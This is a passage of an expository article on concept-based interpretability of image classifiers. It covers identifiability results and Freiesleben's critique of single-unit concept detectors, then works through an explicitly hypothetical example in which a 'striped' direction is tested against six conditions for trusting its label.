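Knowing only that the unit is on for half of the pictures is not enough to distinguish a perfect detector from one that is wrong half the time. Squires and Ravikumar show that, for a broad class of models, one can find the remaining ambiguity by identifying the changes of description that are compatible with both the assumptions about the concepts and the assumptions about how the layer mixes them. If these changes only reorder and rescale the concepts, the concepts can be recovered.

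*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes this strong form of identifiability from a weak form, in which two solutions may differ by any matrix. Weak identifiability is not enough to label individual units, because a matrix can mix all the units. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that hidden concepts can be recovered without assuming a particular type of model if the classes in the data are diverse enough.

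A few labels or matched examples may help a lot. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried to match the concepts of different models or data types. On real activations, methods without matched examples failed to align individual inputs, but adding matches for as little as 1% of the data was enough to make them work. Labelling a unit is a different task with a similar difficulty, because in both cases the overall distribution does not determine which concept is which.

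### Freiesleben's case against concept units

Freiesleben criticizes an argument he finds common among researchers: networks do tasks that once only people could do, and people use concepts for those tasks, so networks must have learned the same concepts and must store them somewhere, often in single units.

Freiesleben accepts that networks perform well, but not that they must use human concepts to do so. Networks can reuse what they learned on one task for another, which suggests that they learn general patterns. TCAV results suggest that some of these are human concepts. But an imperceptible change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so it must also use patterns that people don't. For example, a sweater's fine texture may predict the label "sweater" well, although nobody relies on it. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

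He is most sceptical about single units. The best examples in Network Dissection had an IoU of about 0.3, only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit, and one network had up to 37 units for "aeroplane". By his reading, removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, so he expects removing all 37 would do little harm. He says he would change his mind if he saw a network in which units are active for human concepts and removing those units stops the concepts from contributing to the prediction.

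Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a unit's mask and the concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.3 corresponds to 46% precision and 46% recall. The mask's fixed size also lowers the score for large concepts. A network with 37 aeroplane units can also satisfy Marconato and colleagues' definition, as long as nothing other than aeroplanes changes those units' activations.

Freiesleben's expectation about groups of units is doubtful too. Removing 20 of 512 units left a network barely able to recognise ski resorts, although Bau and colleagues chose those units for the damage their removal caused, not for their labels. Their experiment on an image generator comes closer to meeting his challenge. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed about half of the trees and changed little else. Freiesleben mentions only briefly that a random rotation reduced the number of unique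 detectors by 80%, which is also hard to explain if units have no special relation to concepts.

None of these results shows a single hidden unit that represents a concept by Freiesleben's standard. The effect on trees required 20 units and was only partial, and units are often polysemantic. The evidence therefore supports his claim that networks do not generally store one concept in one unit, but not the stronger claim that units are no better than arbitrary directions.

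### Six conditions, applied to a "striped" direction

Suppose a network sorts photographs into 50 kinds of animal, and a researcher has fitted a direction for "striped" in one of its later layers. The direction "fires" when the value along it exceeds 1. The table lists six conditions for trusting the label, with invented results for this example.

| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10,000 new photographs, 500 of them striped | Fires on 520, of which 450 are striped (precision 87%, recall 90%) |
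| Separation from correlated concepts | 200 striped animals away from grass, 200 plain animals on grass | Fires on 174 and 3 |
| Better than a fitting random baseline | F1 score compared with 1,000 fits to shuffled labels, and with a fit to an untrained copy | 0.88, against at most 0.14 and 0.31 |
| Stability | Ten refits with new examples, and a second collection of photographs | Cosines of at least 0.91; precision 83%, recall 88% |
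| Use by the network | Replace the value along the direction with its average | Accuracy on zebras falls from 90% to 61%; random directions cost at most 3 points |
| Coverage of other behaviour | Share of the direction's total effect that falls on striped photographs | 51% |

The first five results are good, and the sixth is not.

For detection, the number of photographs that matters depends on the score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a margin of error for precision,

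r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of inputs on which the unit fires and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For recall, n is the number of inputs that show the concept. With 520 firings and a risk of 5%, the margin is 6 percentage points. If the researcher had instead picked "striped" as the best of 1,000 candidate labels, δ would have to be divided by 1,000, and the margin would grow to 10 points.

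Plain accuracy is easier to estimate, but for rare concepts it can be high even when most of a unit's firings are false alarms. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a unit has an accuracy of 95% although only 1.8% of its firings are correct.

The test for separation needs images with stripes but no grass and images with grass but no stripes, so that the two are no longer correlated. A probe trained on false positives, with no examples of its concept, can do well at detection but should fail this test. The researcher can also edit images to check the two requirements of the formal definition. Suppose adding faint stripes to plain animals raises the direction's average value from 0.1 to 1.2, bold stripes raise it to 1.7, and adding grass changes it by only 0.02. The direction then follows stripes in a consistent order and does not follow grass. But these tests cover only the alternatives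 the researcher thought of.

A random baseline should have the same opportunities to match a concept as the direction or latent it is compared with. A fitted direction should outperform directions fitted to shuffled labels, as in a permutation test. A latent chosen from 70,000 should outperform the best of 70,000 random directions. A claim that training produced the match requires comparison with an untrained network.

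Broader claims need to be stable under more changes. A claim about one network has to hold for new photographs and when the directions are refitted. Yan and colleagues resample the photographs, repeat the labelling, and report a set of candidate concepts that contains the right one with a stated probability. A claim about animal classifiers in general also has to hold for networks trained from other random seeds. Because these networks do not share coordinates, researchers should compare which photographs activate each direction, rather than the cosines between directions.

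The test of whether the network uses the "striped" direction should compare it with random directions along which the layer's activity varies as much across photographs. Otherwise, removing the "striped" direction could do more damage just because it removes more of the layer's activity.

The sixth condition fails because of the photographs of birds. The table below divides the 10,000 photographs into three groups. Its last two columns show how much the network's loss changes, whether up or down, when the researcher removes the "striped" direction.

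| Photographs | Number | Average value | Firings | Average change in loss | Share of total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 500 | 1.5 | 450 | 0.60 | 51% |
| Feathered, not striped | 1,000 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Other | 8,500 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.01 | 15% |

Feathers raise the value to about 0.6, too low to make the direction fire, so they hardly affect precision. The separation test did not detect this effect because feathers and stripes are not correlated in these photographs. But later layers use the moderate values too, and removing the direction lowers accuracy on parrots from 88% to 69%. The direction is not aligned with stripes by Marconato and colleagues' definition, because feathers change its value while stripes stay fixed.

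### What each kind of explanation needs

Whether this failure matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Use by the network | Coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This unit or direction represents stripes" | Not needed | All inputs | All four |
| "The zebra output is sensitive to stripes" | For zebras | Pictures of zebras | All four, with the baseline applied to the sensitivity score |
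| "This edit changes how the model treats stripes and nothing else" | Needed | All inputs that the edit affects | All four |
| "Stripes play no part" | Must be absent | Every route through the network | High recall, stability, and a test known to detect a real influence |

The name "striped" is incomplete. "High for stripes, moderate for feathers" would be more accurate and would help users avoid reading a value of 0.6 as faint stripes. A report that the zebra output is sensitive to stripes could still be sound, because pictures of zebras rarely contain feathers.

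If an engineer wants the network to rely less on stripes, removing the direction from every photograph would make the network worse at recognising parrots. Removing it only when it fires would change 520 photographs, of which just 10 show unstriped feathered animals. Precision now matters more, because every false alarm leads to an unwanted edit. Recall also matters, because the network would still use the direction for the 50 striped animals where it doesn't fire.

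The hardest claim to certify is that a concept plays no part in a network's output, because finding one unused direction is not enough. For example, grass could still affect whether a network answers "zebra" even if removing a "grass" direction changes nothing. A second direction might carry the same information, the network might encode grass in a nonlinear form that the probe missed, or the effect might pass through another layer.

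Poor separation between concepts is less of a problem when removing a direction never changes the output. If the direction mixes grass with sky, neither concept affects the output through that direction, unless their effects cancel.

A safer test is to change the grass in the photographs and check whether the network's answer changes. If the answer stays the same in all 300 randomly chosen zebra photographs, the researcher can be 95% confident that such edits change fewer than about 1% of answers, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result applies only to photographs and edits of the kind tested. To check that the test could have found a problem, the researcher can train a copy of the network on photographs in which grass reliably indicates the correct answer, and confirm that the same edits change the copy's answers.
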